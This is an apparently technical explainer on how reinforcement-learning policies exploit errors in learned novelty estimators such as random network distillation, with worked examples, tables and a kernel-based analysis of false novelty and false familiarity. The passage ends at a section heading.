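# How policies exploit the errors of learned novelty estimators

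## Novelty bonuses and what it means to exploit one

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behavior to collect more reward in the long run. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. The agent learns from data produced by its own actions rather than from a prepared dataset. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent that reaches only a small part of its environment therefore learns only about that part and goes on to make poor decisions. Exploration is whatever the agent does to reach the rest of the environment.

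The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. That works when rewards are common, but when they are sparse, random actions rarely reach anything to learn from. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that rewards in the game are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, and that a random agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. At the time of *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016), most published agents averaged a score close to zero on the game.

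Both groups gave their agents extra reward for reaching new observations. The agent learns from the game's reward plus this novelty bonus, which many papers call intrinsic reward. Within 50 million frames, the 2016 agent learned to move consistently through 15 rooms. The 2018 agent averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for the underlying learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Agents trained on the bonus alone still got through more than half the rooms. The 2018 method, random network distillation (RND), scores novelty by how badly a trained network imitates a fixed random one. Jeong, Lee and colleagues, in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026), still call it a standard component of modern pipelines.

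### The bonus that true counts would give

In an environment with few states, novelty is easy to define by counting visits. Each time the agent reaches a state, it receives a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has reached that state so far. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.2 on the 25th and 0.1 on the 100th, so the policy gets more bonus from states it has visited less.

The square root comes from statistics. When an agent estimates an action's average reward from N tries, its uncertainty shrinks as 1/√N, so the bonus is roughly proportional to that uncertainty. Strehl and Littman proved in 2008 that an agent with such a bonus behaves near-optimally after a bounded number of mistakes. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this kind of result holds even when the environment is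 highly random. A bonus of 1/N shrinks faster, reaching 0.01 on the hundredth visit, a tenth of the 1/√N bonus. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof that bonuses which shrink that fast cannot give the same guarantee. Practitioners use 1/N anyway, and *SUN* (2026) ranks candidate goals by it. In either version, the ideal bonus falls every time N rises and never goes back up.

Count-based bonuses stop working when the agent observes a screen. Burda and colleagues gave their novelty estimator single grayscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels. If a skull moves one pixel to the left, the new frame is, strictly, a state the agent has never reached. If nearly every frame has N = 1, nearly every frame earns a bonus of 1, and the bonus no longer guides the agent toward any particular state.

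In Freeway, another Atari game, a chicken crosses a busy road. In one test by Bellemare and colleagues, the chicken reached the top of the screen 1,285 times. An exact count of whole frames would spread these arrivals over many separate tallies because the cars were in different positions each time, whereas a person would count 1,285 visits to one place. Robots have a similar problem because joint angles and positions vary continuously, so an exact value may never recur.

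### The training loop

So a trained model takes the place of the tally. RND is one such novelty estimator. Another family derives pseudo-counts, estimated visit counts, from a model of how probable each observation is. Whatever the model, it learns while the policy learns, and from the policy's own experience. In RND one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The policy plays for a stretch, 128 steps in each of 128 parallel copies of the game in the standard setup.
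2. The estimator, in its current state, scores every observation. The score, divided by a running measure of how much such bonuses vary, becomes the novelty bonus.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy toward actions that led to more game reward and more bonus.
4. The estimator trains on the observations just gathered, which lowers its score for them and for others like them.

Burda and colleagues repeated this 30,000 times, for about two billion frames. The bonus for a new room fades as the estimator trains, so the policy has to learn how to reach the room before then. When they moved from 32 to 128 parallel games, they trained the estimator on only a quarter of the frames so that its learning wouldn't speed up along with the policy's.

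Lobel and colleagues' agent instead stores past observations in a memory, and after every step both the estimator and the agent's value network train on small samples drawn from it. The bonus is stored there when the agent visits a state, so the agent may later learn from a bonus that the estimator would no longer give.

In both arrangements the reward is the output of a network that is still training, so it can rise again after falling. A count-based bonus can't do this, because true counts only go up. In *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal trained an agent on the RND bonus alone in a small square grid and mapped the bonus during training. In the top left corner, the bonus was about zero in episode 10 but the highest on the grid by episode 20. The cause might be forgetting or feature drift (a change in the learned representation behind the score).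 The paper reports that such rises can occur even with a larger network.

### False novelty and false familiarity

A novelty estimator depends on generalization, which means applying what a model learned from its training data to inputs outside that data. Burda and colleagues showed the useful kind with handwritten digits. They trained RND's network on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, then measured its error on held-back images of that other digit. The more examples of the digit the training mixture contained, the lower the error. The error therefore reflected how many similar images the network had seen, much as a count would, even for images it had not trained on.

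A learned novelty estimator can err by giving a high bonus to an observation similar to ones the agent has seen often (false novelty), or a low bonus to an observation unlike any the agent has seen (false familiarity).

An agent trained to play Pokémon Red gives a clear example of false novelty. Whidden, a programmer whose account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), rewarded the agent whenever the screen, shrunk to a smaller image, had no close match among the screens already stored. This worked well at first and got the agent out of the starting room, but then the agent stopped in one part of the first town. Animated water, animated flowers and wandering characters there kept producing screens that differed from every stored one by just enough to count as new, so the agent got more reward by standing there than by walking to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold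 for what counted as new, which stopped these rewards, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

The same kind of game can also produce false familiarity. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) describes an agent whose bonus depended on how far a compressed version of the current frame lay from earlier ones. When a character spoke a new line in the usual dialogue box, the frame scored as a near-duplicate because the words take up so little of the screen, even though a player would say the new line was what mattered. The project added a separate reward for new text.

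Both errors come from the chosen measure of similarity between observations. By the water, the pixels keep changing although nothing in the game does, while in the dialogue box the pixels barely change although the game has moved on. Jeong and colleagues define a sound novelty score in terms of such a measure. Given a distance between observations, everything within some short distance of the training data should score below one level, and everything beyond some longer distance should score above a second, higher level. False novelty breaks the first condition and false familiarity breaks the second. They note that the distance and the cut-offs depend on the task, so two people can reasonably disagree about whether a given score is an error.

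Neither game example used a trained estimator. Whidden's looked up stored screens and the other used a fixed random compression, which makes their mistakes easy to see. Trained networks also err in both directions. *Adventurer* (2025) reports that a common novelty score, a network's error in reconstructing an image, is relatively large for both visited and unvisited states. Lobel and colleagues found that their count-predicting network, by default, tends to give a bonus close to zero to a state very different from its training data, where the bonus should be highest. Jeong and colleagues call the same failure in RND overgeneralization.

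Irreducible randomness is a different cause of a lasting bonus. In this "noisy TV" problem, static or coin flips keep producing outcomes that no amount of training could predict. Dharna and colleagues classify the Pokémon case as a noisy TV problem. It is a borderline case, but changing what the lookup treated as alike was enough to end the lasting bonus, which makes it a matter of generalization.

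### Errors, and policies that collect on them

With a true count to compare against, the two kinds of error fit on one line:

estimated bonus = 1/√N + error

A positive error is false novelty and a negative one is false familiarity. The numbers below are invented, but they show the arithmetic.

| Observation | True visits N | 1/√N | Estimator's bonus | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor the agent crosses constantly | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
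| Animated water beside the corridor | 100 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| New dialogue in a familiar box | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The N for the water depends on a prior decision to treat all its frames as one place. The subtraction also requires a common scale, which most estimators lack. RND's raw output is a distance between the outputs of two neural networks, and Lobel and colleagues observe that nobody can say in advance how fast it falls with repeated visits. In a task that never ends, an error that is the same everywhere doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it adds a constant to every step's reward. A policy can exploit errors that are larger in some places than in others.

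Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018), in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, analyzed how bonuses that are too large or too small affect a count-based algorithm with provable guarantees. If the bonus is too large by a factor of √p, the bound on the number of samples the algorithm needs grows by a factor of p, which they call a rather mild effect. A bonus that is too small weakens the guarantee itself, and they warn that it can make exploration fail altogether.

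The effect stays mild only while the estimated counts remain within a fixed multiple of the true ones. Suppose the bonus on the animated water stayed at 0.5 permanently. After 10,000 visits the true bonus would be 0.01, so the estimate would be fifty times too large, and p would be 2,500 and would keep growing with every visit. A persistent bonus can also pull the finished policy away from the best solution to the actual task, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns.

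A policy exploits a novelty bonus when it more often visits places where the estimator overstates novelty than a policy rewarded using true visit counts would in the same environment. The comparison is needed because every policy passes through some of these places. If the estimator scores the starting room too high, for example, all agents will spend time there. Suppose 60% of a policy's visits are to such places, compared with 20% for a policy rewarded using true counts. The 40-point difference is evidence of exploitation, but the 60% alone would prove little, as would a video of an agent lingering in one of these places.

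The agent can do all this without intending anything or representing the estimator. The learning algorithm raises the probability of actions that came before high reward, so if those actions lead to the water, the agent ends up there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the general rule that the policy optimizes the implemented reward, whatever the designer had in mind. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about agents in the dungeon game NetHack that learned to stay on early levels and kill monsters for points, writing that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

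A policy does not automatically find the errors in its novelty estimator. In the grid experiment, Mahankali and colleagues compared the RND bonus collected by the trained agent with that of an agent moving at random. The trained agent collected 219 to the random agent's 41 in episode 10, but only 15 to 27 in episode 15 and 0.19 to 10.64 in episode 30. Some of this decline is expected, because the estimator had just trained on the places the agent often visits, and a bonus based on true visit counts would have dropped there as well. But Mahankali and colleagues also computed the path that would collect the most bonus under each version of the estimator, and the agent's path rarely resembled it. In this experiment, which used one small grid and one learning algorithm, the estimator could be badly wrong in a corner of the map while the policy trained on it went somewhere else.

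## Which errors a policy can keep exploiting

When a policy collects a bonus that is too high, it also gathers data that could correct the error. In random network distillation, every visit to an overrated state gives the predictor another example to train on, so the bonus there usually falls. A policy can keep exploiting an error only if the error persists through those visits or returns after them.

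### Curiosity as a game

The idea of rewarding an agent for a model's mistakes goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990) describes a controller network that chooses actions and a model network that learns to predict their results. He proposed giving the controller extra reward whenever the model's prediction was wrong. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he expected that as the model learned from its mistakes, the reward would disappear, and the controller would get "bored" and move on to parts of the environment that the model couldn't yet predict.

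The two networks therefore push the same quantity in opposite directions. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, write RND in this form:

max over π, min over f: the average of ‖f(s) − e(s)‖² over the states s that π visits

Here π is the policy, f the predictor and e the fixed target. Policy training raises the average by changing which states go into it, and predictor training lowers it by changing f.

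Schmidhuber later argued, in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), that generative adversarial networks (GANs) are a special case of his 1990 scheme. A GAN trains a generator to produce realistic images by fooling a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. In his account, the generator takes the controller's role and each image is an action, whose effect is 1 if the image belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise. The second network predicts that effect, and the generator is rewarded when the prediction is wrong. Each game ends after one action, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy may need hundreds of actions to reach an observation that earns a reward.

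The RND predictor is trained only to reduce its average error on the frames in its training batch, so the comparison is misleading if it suggests that the estimator is an opponent. Its loss has no term for the policy or the bonus the policy has collected. A room's score falls because the predictor has trained on frames from that room, and if those frames stop arriving, a wrong score can stay wrong indefinitely. The policy's gains and the estimator's losses also don't cancel out, because the policy receives the game's own reward as well, which the estimator's training doesn't affect. RND also divides the bonus by a running measure of its variation, so halving every score doesn't halve the policy's bonus once that measure has adjusted.

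If each side in a game like this responds only to the other's latest move, play can cycle without converging, as in rock-paper-scissors. Lee and colleagues point to a variant that does converge, in which each side responds to the average of the other's past moves, and they note that RND and similar methods omit this averaging. Convergence alone wouldn't produce a policy that explores, because in a predictable environment the prediction error would end at zero everywhere and the bonus would no longer affect the policy.

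Lee and colleagues' own method replaces the predictor with a density model q. When the aim is to visit all states equally, the bonus is −log q(s), which is high for states that the model rates as improbable. They prove that the best policy against the best-fitting q is the one that spreads its visits most evenly, on the assumption that the density model can match any policy's visits exactly. Without that assumption, a standard identity splits the bonus:

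average bonus = entropy of the policy's visits + misfit of the density model

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its visits. The misfit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the visits and the model q, is zero when the model matches the visits. Policy training raises the sum of entropy and misfit, whether the increase comes from one or both.

If the reward is the negative log of the probability the model gives the current room, a policy that divides its time equally among four rooms earns log 4, or about 1.39, per step under a perfectly fitted model. If the model can never give one flickering room a probability above 0.25, however often the policy goes there, a policy that never leaves that room also earns 1.39 per step, all of it from the model's misfit. With a limit of 0.2, staying there would earn 1.61 per step, more than exploring.

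### A reward that keeps moving

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the reward for an action in a given state stays the same. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) treats the novelty bonus as a function whose parameters determine what counts as novel. Training the estimator changes those parameters, so the assumption fails.

The policy adjusts late to changes in the novelty bonus. Many agents learn to estimate the total reward that will follow each action, and according to *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020), the bonus for reaching a new area persists in that estimate. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the resulting policy as maximizing a mixture of old and current bonuses, which slows its coverage of the environment.

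The policy's lag behind the bonus can make exploitation easier or harder. The policy may keep returning to a place whose bonus has already gone, but it may also miss a high bonus that lasts only briefly. Each iteration of the standard RND loop gathers 16,384 observations. If an overrated room appears often among them, the predictor may remove most of the error after the policy has adjusted toward the room only once.

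### Why the top score tends to be too high

A policy can end up at overrated places even when the estimator is right on average. Suppose ten rooms all have a true bonus of 0.2, and the estimator's scores scatter around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy goes to the room with the highest score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, that score is on average 0.15 above the true bonus. With a hundred rooms, it is 0.25 above. The room with the highest score usually has a large positive error, so the errors the policy encounters are a biased sample of the estimator's errors.

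While true bonuses differ widely, an error of 0.1 won't often reverse the order of a new room and one with 100 visits. Later, the true bonuses of a room with 100 visits and a room with 400 differ by only 0.05, so the same error often determines where the policy goes. If an estimator doesn't become more accurate as exploration proceeds, its errors therefore influence the policy more late in training than early.

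The same effect inflates estimates of an action's future reward. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) builds on Double DQN, a learning algorithm that reduces this inflation by using one network to pick the next action and another to score it. A second novelty estimator could reduce random errors in the same way, but it wouldn't help with errors both estimators share, such as a high score for animated water.

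### Three rooms

The next example uses invented numbers and a simplified policy that always goes to the room with the highest estimate.

| Room | True bonus | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with 100 visits | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| B, with 10 visits | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0 |
| C, unvisited | 1.0 | 0.05 | −0.95 |

With true bonuses the policy would go straight to C, but with the estimates it goes to A. Suppose training shrinks A's error to 0.4/√(1+k) after k further visits, and the true bonuses stay fixed for now. A's estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.38, then 0.33, then 0.30. The policy therefore makes three visits to A because of the false novelty before A's estimate falls below B's 0.316 and it moves to B.

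Now suppose training cannot remove the error in A's estimate. The estimate stays at 0.50, and the policy stays at A. Even if the true bonus falls with further visits, the policy stays there because the estimate never drops below 0.40.

The policy doesn't reach C in either version. If the true bonuses in A and B fall as 1/√N and A's error shrinks as before, the policy does eventually enter C. A's score takes about 715 more visits to fall to 0.05 and B's takes about 390, so the policy first enters C after roughly 1,100 visits to A and B. This assumes that C's score stays at 0.05 in the meantime. The estimator already scores C as if it resembled familiar places, so training on A and B could lower C's score too. If C's score falls as fast as the others, the policy never enters C.

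The example is too favorable to the estimator in one respect, because it lets the policy read C's score before going there. Wahab and colleagues point out that a reward bonus can bring an agent back to a place but cannot attract it there for the first time. A real agent would more likely wander into C by chance, receive 0.05 where a true count would have given 1.0, and have little reason to return.

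Visiting C doesn't correct its score either. RND's training step lowers the error on whatever the agent has just seen, so C's score drops further. The score becomes accurate only when C's true bonus has fallen to match it, after more than 400 visits.

### What makes an error last

A's error corrected itself in the first version because the policy visited A, the network could fit the observations there, the fit lasted, and it carried over to the next frame from the same room. An error lasts when one of these conditions fails.

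| Source of the error | Effect of more visits |
|---|---|
| Too little training on a place so far | The error shrinks |
| Something the network cannot fit | The score falls to a floor above zero and stays there |
| Forgetting or feature drift | The score falls, then rises again |
| Endless distinct but uninformative frames | The score falls for old frames, not for the next one |
| False familiarity | Visits are rare, and in RND they lower the score further |

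Even a small error can matter if it never shrinks. A permanent error of size ε gives a larger bonus than any correctly scored place with more than 1/ε² visits. A's error of 0.4 therefore exceeds the bonus of every correctly scored room with seven or more visits, and an error of 0.05 exceeds that of every such room with more than 400. The harm depends on the game's own reward, which may be large enough to outweigh a bonus of 0.05. Designers can also multiply the whole bonus by a factor that decays over time, which *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* allows for in its formula. This shrinks A's bonus relative to the game's reward, but A's bonus stays larger than B's and C's.

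Schmidhuber's 1990 rule didn't account for such floors. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), he conceded that the rule "optimistically assumed" that the predictor improves wherever its error is high. Noise and the predictor's computational limits can both prevent that improvement. In 1991, he had already proposed rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead of error. In a test world with 100 states and partly random reactions, the model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random search, but he didn't compare the new rule with the old one.

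In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) define the floor as the error that would remain on an observed change once the model had finished training, and they subtract an estimate of it from the reward. In theory the floor consists only of randomness in the environment, but they note that in practice it also includes whatever the particular network and training procedure cannot learn. The 1990 rule amounts to setting the floor to zero. Their experiments use one small grid world, so they show little about floors in image-based games.

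Forgetting produces the rock-paper-scissors pattern. Schmidhuber described the cause in 1990. When the controller moves into a new part of the environment, training there overwrites the weights that held the model's knowledge of the old part. In the three rooms, the estimator might learn A while the policy is there, then forget it while the policy is at B, until A looks new again. A policy that moved back and forth would collect A's false bonus each time it returned. Rewarding improvement doesn't obviously prevent this. Bhaskara and Wang observe that Schmidhuber's 1991 reward, like the 1990 one, depends only on the current observation. The policy therefore isn't penalized when the estimator loses accuracy at A during its time at B, and it is rewarded when it returns and the estimator relearns A.

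In the endless-frame case, the estimator may be right about every frame it has seen and still give too large a bonus. Suppose the animated water, flowers and wandering characters in Pokémon Red can combine into M different frames, and the estimator treats each one as a separate place. After T visits spread evenly, each frame has T/M visits, so the bonus is √(M/T). The true bonus for the spot is 1/√T, so the estimator's is too large by a factor of √M. With 10,000 frames and a million visits, the policy still gets 0.1 per visit instead of 0.001.

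That bonus does fall, so an error with a finite M eventually corrects itself. The correction can still take many samples, since under Ali Taïga and colleagues' analysis the bound on the number of samples would grow 10,000-fold in this case. When frames never recur, as with television static, an estimator that treats each one as separate never lowers its bonus. Real networks generalize to some extent, so their effective M is below the raw number of frames.

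False familiarity lasts because the policy stays away from the affected states, whereas the other lasting errors need the policy to keep visiting. Schmidhuber's 1990 paper describes a similar problem he called deadlock, where the controller repeats one action because an imperfect model makes it look best, so the model never learns what the alternatives would do. His controller learned through the model's predictions, without any curiosity reward, but C faces the same problem. His solution was to have the controller learn how random its own actions should be.

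An agent that explores by random actions can take exponentially long to find a reward. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, describes a chain of n states where one action moves the agent forward, the other sends it back to the start, and the only reward is at the end. An agent with visit counts needs about n episodes to reach the reward, while an agent acting at random needs on the order of 2ⁿ. With 20 states, that is about 20 episodes against about a million. If a novelty estimator wrongly scored the later states as familiar, the agent would have to cross them by chance.

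### What an upper bound guarantees

The counting methods with proofs behind them ask something specific of the bonus. Take a one-step choice between actions, each with an average observed reward r̂ and a bonus b, and suppose that every action's true reward lies within b of r̂. The agent picks the action a with the highest r̂ + b. Call the best action a*. Then

true(a*) ≤ r̂(a*) + b(a*) ≤ r̂(a) + b(a) ≤ true(a) + 2b(a)

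A wrong choice of a therefore has a regret of at most 2b(a). Each such choice adds a visit to a, which shrinks b(a), so the agent can't keep making the same large mistake.

The argument fails at the first inequality if the best action's bonus is too small. Suppose C leads to a reward of 0.8. With no visits, its r̂ is 0 and its bonus is 0.05, so the sum is 0.05 and nothing limits how much reward the agent loses by avoiding C.

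When there are many steps, the same idea applies to the total reward that follows an action. Arjovsky requires that the agent's estimates, with bonuses included, never fall below the true optimal values, and that the bonus shrink to zero. False familiarity can violate the first condition. Floors, forgetting and endless frames violate the second. A's initial 0.50 violates neither if it can come down, since a bonus that is too high is still an upper bound.

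Arjovsky's formula for the one-step case also has a safeguard that a learned score usually lacks. Its bonus is proportional to log k/√N, where k is the total number of choices so far. If the agent neglects an action, its N stays fixed while k grows, so its bonus rises until the agent tries it again, whereas nothing comparable raises C's 0.05.

Scaling up the whole bonus can restore the bound for a while. C's bonus has to grow twentyfold to reach 1.0, but A's and B's then grow twentyfold too, so the order of the rooms doesn't change. B still needs about 400 visits in all before its bonus falls to C's. Larger bonuses also distort the final policy more. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* notes that theory already calls for larger bonuses than practitioners use.

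Pseudo-counts would keep the guarantee if their ratio to the true counts settled to a fixed value. Arjovsky objects that using them would then gain little, because they are meant to let similar states share a count, and that sharing is what lets a density model miss an important state. Wahab and colleagues avoid calling their bonus an upper confidence bound, because it isn't clear that it is a valid one. Their method adds the bonus when the agent chooses an action, so the agent can favor actions it has never tried. They show that with a large enough ensemble of networks and a suitable scale, the agent's initial values are optimistic with high probability. That result covers the start of training, before the estimator can generalize wrongly from what the agent has seen.

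## Predicting where random network distillation will be wrong

Random network distillation (RND) is simple enough to analyze before a training run. Its score depends only on two networks and the frames they receive, so much of what makes a frame score too high or too low follows from the algorithm.

### How RND computes its bonus

Burda and colleagues first let a random agent play for a small number of steps while the program records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every pixel. They then create two neural networks, each of which turns a frame into a list of numbers. The target, f, keeps its random starting weights for the whole run. The predictor, f̂, learns to reproduce the target's output. Each new frame goes through four steps:

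1. The program subtracts each pixel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which is called whitening. It then limits the result to between −5 and 5.
2. Both networks process the whitened frame z. The raw score is the squared distance between their outputs, ‖f̂(z) − f(z)‖². If the target's output is (1, 2) and the predictor's is (0.5, 2.5), the score is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.
3. The program divides the score by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, which are the discounted sums of bonuses over time. The result is the novelty bonus.
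4. Gradient descent adjusts the predictor to reduce the same squared error on recent frames. The program also updates μ and σ.

Whitening matters more here than in most networks because the target's weights are fixed and can't adapt to the scale of the pixels. Burda and colleagues warn that without it, the target's output may barely vary from frame to frame and carry little information about them. OpenAI, where they developed the method, reported that getting such details right determined whether an agent could pass the first level of Montezuma's Revenge or never left the first room.

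Dividing the bonus by the standard deviation of the returns keeps it on a similar scale across games and over time. Every frame in a batch gets the same divisor, so this doesn't change which frames score highest. Burda and colleagues limit the game's own reward to between −1 and 1, but not the bonus, so a frame with fifty times the usual score gets fifty times the usual bonus.

Both networks receive a single frame, whereas the policy receives the last four. A single frame may not show which way a skull is moving, and it doesn't show how many keys the agent has already used. Two situations that differ only in details like these get the same score, so the second scores as familiar once the agent has seen the first often enough. Training the predictor longer cannot remove this false familiarity.

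### Four reasons for a high error

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a network's prediction error can be high:

- **Amount of training data:** the network has trained on few similar examples.
- **Randomness:** the quantity it has to predict is itself random.
- **Model misspecification:** the network lacks information it needs, or is too limited to represent the right function.
- **Learning dynamics:** the network could represent the right function, but training fails to find it.

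Prediction error measures novelty only when it comes from a lack of training data. Burda and colleagues claim that RND removes two other sources of error, randomness and misspecification. The target is a fixed function, so the same whitened frame always produces the same output. The predictor receives the same frame as the target, and if the two networks have the same architecture, some setting of the predictor's weights would copy the target perfectly.

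*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* compares RND with an agent that predicts the next frame's random features from the current frame and action, with everything else the same. The games repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so an agent near a doorway can't know which room it will be in a step later. In Montezuma's Revenge, the next-frame agent moved back and forth between two rooms, where its prediction error persisted. It averaged 400 points, against 8,152 for RND. This is good evidence that removing this kind of randomness from the prediction target matters in that game.

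OpenAI's announcement of RND goes further and calls it "immune to the noisy-TV problem". It lists only three reasons for error and omits learning dynamics, which the paper doesn't claim to remove. The claim is also too strong for television static. The target's output for one frame of static is fixed, but the next frame is an input the predictor has never trained on. Unless the predictor generalizes from earlier static, its error on the new frame is high because it has too little training data, and the policy collects the same bonus as it would from randomness. Jeong and colleagues reach this conclusion from their own analysis, predicting that novelty persists wherever the target varies in ways that are hard for the predictor to learn, whether or not the variation comes from noise.

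### What the handwritten-digit experiment tested

If the predictor can represent the target exactly, a powerful enough training method might find that exact copy. Every frame would then score zero, including frames from rooms the agent had never entered. Burda and colleagues raised this objection and answered it with the digit experiment described earlier, in which the predictor's error on a digit fell as that digit took up more of a training set otherwise made of images of the digit 0. They concluded that standard gradient-based training doesn't overgeneralize in this way.

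The experiment answers the extreme version of the objection, that the predictor might learn to copy the target everywhere. Such a predictor would have had almost no error on any digit, however few examples of it were in the training data. But a predictor could still match the target on some unfamiliar inputs. Training on zeros alone might halve the error on sevens, and the error would still fall as sevens were added. The experiment also didn't test images that lie between two groups on which the predictor is accurate, where it might match the target by chance.

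Other researchers did find that the bonus disappears too readily. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of RND. One is that the predictor adapts so well over time that the bonus vanishes, which the paper suggests could be called generalization. The other is that the method depends on a suitable initialization of the target, which Burda and colleagues' concern about the target's output also implies.

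### A hole in the middle of the data

Jeong and colleagues trained standard RND on two-dimensional points that lie on a circle. The center of the circle is far from all the training data, so a good novelty score would be high there, but the RND score was low. The range of scores inside the circle overlapped with the range in the band of well-covered points, so no threshold could separate visited from unvisited places. Some regions outside the circle did score high, so a designer who had tested only those would have concluded that the estimator was working.

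The result doesn't contradict the digit experiment, which measured whether more data on a digit lowers its error. Jeong and colleagues measured whether the error stays high where data is missing, and in the hole it didn't.

Suppose the target network has one input and one output, and its random weights happen to make it nearly straight between two clusters of training points, one at −1 and one at 1. Its output is −1 at the first cluster and 3 at the second. A predictor that fits both clusters and also runs straight between them outputs 1 at the midpoint, where the target's output is about 1 too. The error at the midpoint is therefore close to zero, although the predictor never trained there.

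*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) reports this pattern in a related method, which adds a trainable network to a fixed random one and measures uncertainty by how much ten such pairs disagree. In a synthetic curve-fitting task, the disagreement collapsed in the gaps between clusters of training points when the fixed networks used ordinary ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Disagreement also collapsed there in an ensemble of ten networks without fixed partners. The fixed ReLU networks were close to linear across the whole range of inputs, as in the straight-line example.

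Burda and colleagues connected RND to ensembles in which each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one. If that sum has to equal zero on the training data, the trainable network has to learn the negative of the fixed one, which is distillation with the sign reversed. Each of RND's outputs then acts roughly like one member of the ensemble, and the squared error estimates how much the members disagree. RND is therefore likely to score novelty too low where the members of such an ensemble agree more than they should.

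### A formula for the score

Jeong and colleagues explain the hole with two measures of similarity between inputs. Mathematicians call such a measure a kernel.

The target kernel, k(x, x′), is the covariance between the target's outputs at x and x′ over random draws of its weights. When it is large, a target that gives a high output at x usually gives one at x′ too. The predictor kernel, Θ(x, x′), also called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on x′ changes the predictor's output at x.

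Let X stand for all the training inputs, K for the table of target similarities among them, and Θ without arguments for the corresponding table of predictor similarities. After training, the predictor's output at a new input x is a weighted sum of the target's outputs at the training inputs, with weights

A = Θ(x, X)(Θ + λI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small regularization constant that makes the inverse well defined. Standard RND has no such term. The error at x is the target's output there minus this weighted sum. Squaring the error and averaging it over possible targets gives

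score = k(x, x) − 2A k(X, x) + A K Aᵀ

The first term is how much the target's output varies at x. The second is how much the error falls because the target's outputs at x and at the training inputs vary together. The third is how much the error rises because the predictor's weighted sum also varies. A real score uses only one random target, but each of its many outputs acts like a separate draw. As the number of outputs grows, the average squared error per output approaches the formula's value.

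### One training frame

The formula is easiest to read with a single training frame x₁, no regularization, and kernels scaled so that every frame has a similarity of 1 to itself. Let p be the predictor similarity between x and x₁, and c the target similarity. The weight A is then just p, and the score is

1 − 2pc + p²

The same expression equals (1 − c²) + (p − c)². No weighting of the output at x₁ can remove the first term, because the target at x₁ gives only limited information about the target at x. The second term is the extra error from the predictor generalizing from x₁ more or less than the target warrants.

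| Frame x | p | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training frame itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Similar for both networks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Similar for the target only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Far from the training frame | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Similar for the predictor only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.63 |

The score of 0.19 is correct if x shows the same place as x₁ with a skull moved by one pixel. It is a case of false familiarity if x is the dialogue box from the Game Boy example with a new line of text, since only a few pixels have changed and both similarities are high.

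Frame x scores 1.63, higher than a frame that has nothing in common with the training data. The predictor carries its output over from x₁, but the target's output at x is almost unrelated to its output at x₁, so the prediction is wrong. If a player would call x and x₁ the same place, the high score is false novelty. With one training frame, a frame scores higher than an unrelated one whenever p is more than twice c.

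This form of false novelty is unlikely when both networks have the same architecture. For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms (constants that each unit adds to its input), both kernels have known formulas that depend only on the angle between two frames of equal size. At 60 degrees, c is about 0.61 and p about 0.47, giving a score of 0.65. At every angle between 0 and 180 degrees, p is smaller than c, so one training frame can't push the score noticeably above 1. The 1.63 case requires a target that varies much faster between frames than the predictor's generalization allows for. A designer can cause this by replacing the random network with random Fourier features, one of the proposed repairs, that vary too quickly.

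Using the same architecture for both networks ensures that the predictor can represent the target and keeps (p − c)² small, but the score is then close to 1 − c², which is low wherever the target changes slowly.

### Two training frames make a hole

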